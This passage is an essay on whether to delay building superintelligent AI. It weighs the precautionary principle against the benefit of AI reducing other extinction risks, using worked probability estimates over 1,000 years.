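Ellen concludes from the precautionary principle that nobody should build self-sufficient learning machinery. There is a strong case for this, because no one can yet give a trustworthy figure for the hazard, so any calculation that favours building the AI depends on a guess. If people wait and the danger turns out to be imaginary, they can still build the AI later, but they may be unable to undo building it if the danger is real.

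But waiting is dangerous too. One of Petillo's readers compared an aligned superintelligence to a guardian angel. It might fail to stop a terrorist from releasing a deadly virus, but people would be more likely to fail without its help. On this view, an AI is worth building if it removes more risk than it adds, even if it isn't perfectly safe.

Suppose that, without AI, wars, pandemics and other dangers had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each year. The total risk over 1,000 years would be about 9.5%. If an AI removed nine-tenths of that yearly risk and added 1 in 100,000 of its own, the total would fall to 2%. If it added 1 in 1,000 instead, the total would rise to 64%. Landry believes that an AI would always add more risk than it removed, but has no published estimate of the risk to support this.

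Comparing risks is a better rule than banning every risk that nobody can bound, because such a ban would also rule out carrying on without AI. But waiting can still be the safer choice. With the same hazard of 1 in 10,000 per year, a 50-year delay adds at most about 0.5% in risk. That would be worthwhile if research during the delay could cut the total risk from AI from 2% to 1%. If the hazard without AI were 1 in 1,000 per year, the same delay could add almost 5%, and research would have to reduce the risk from AI by much more to make waiting worthwhile. Waiting also helps little if a less careful developer builds a superintelligence in the meantime.
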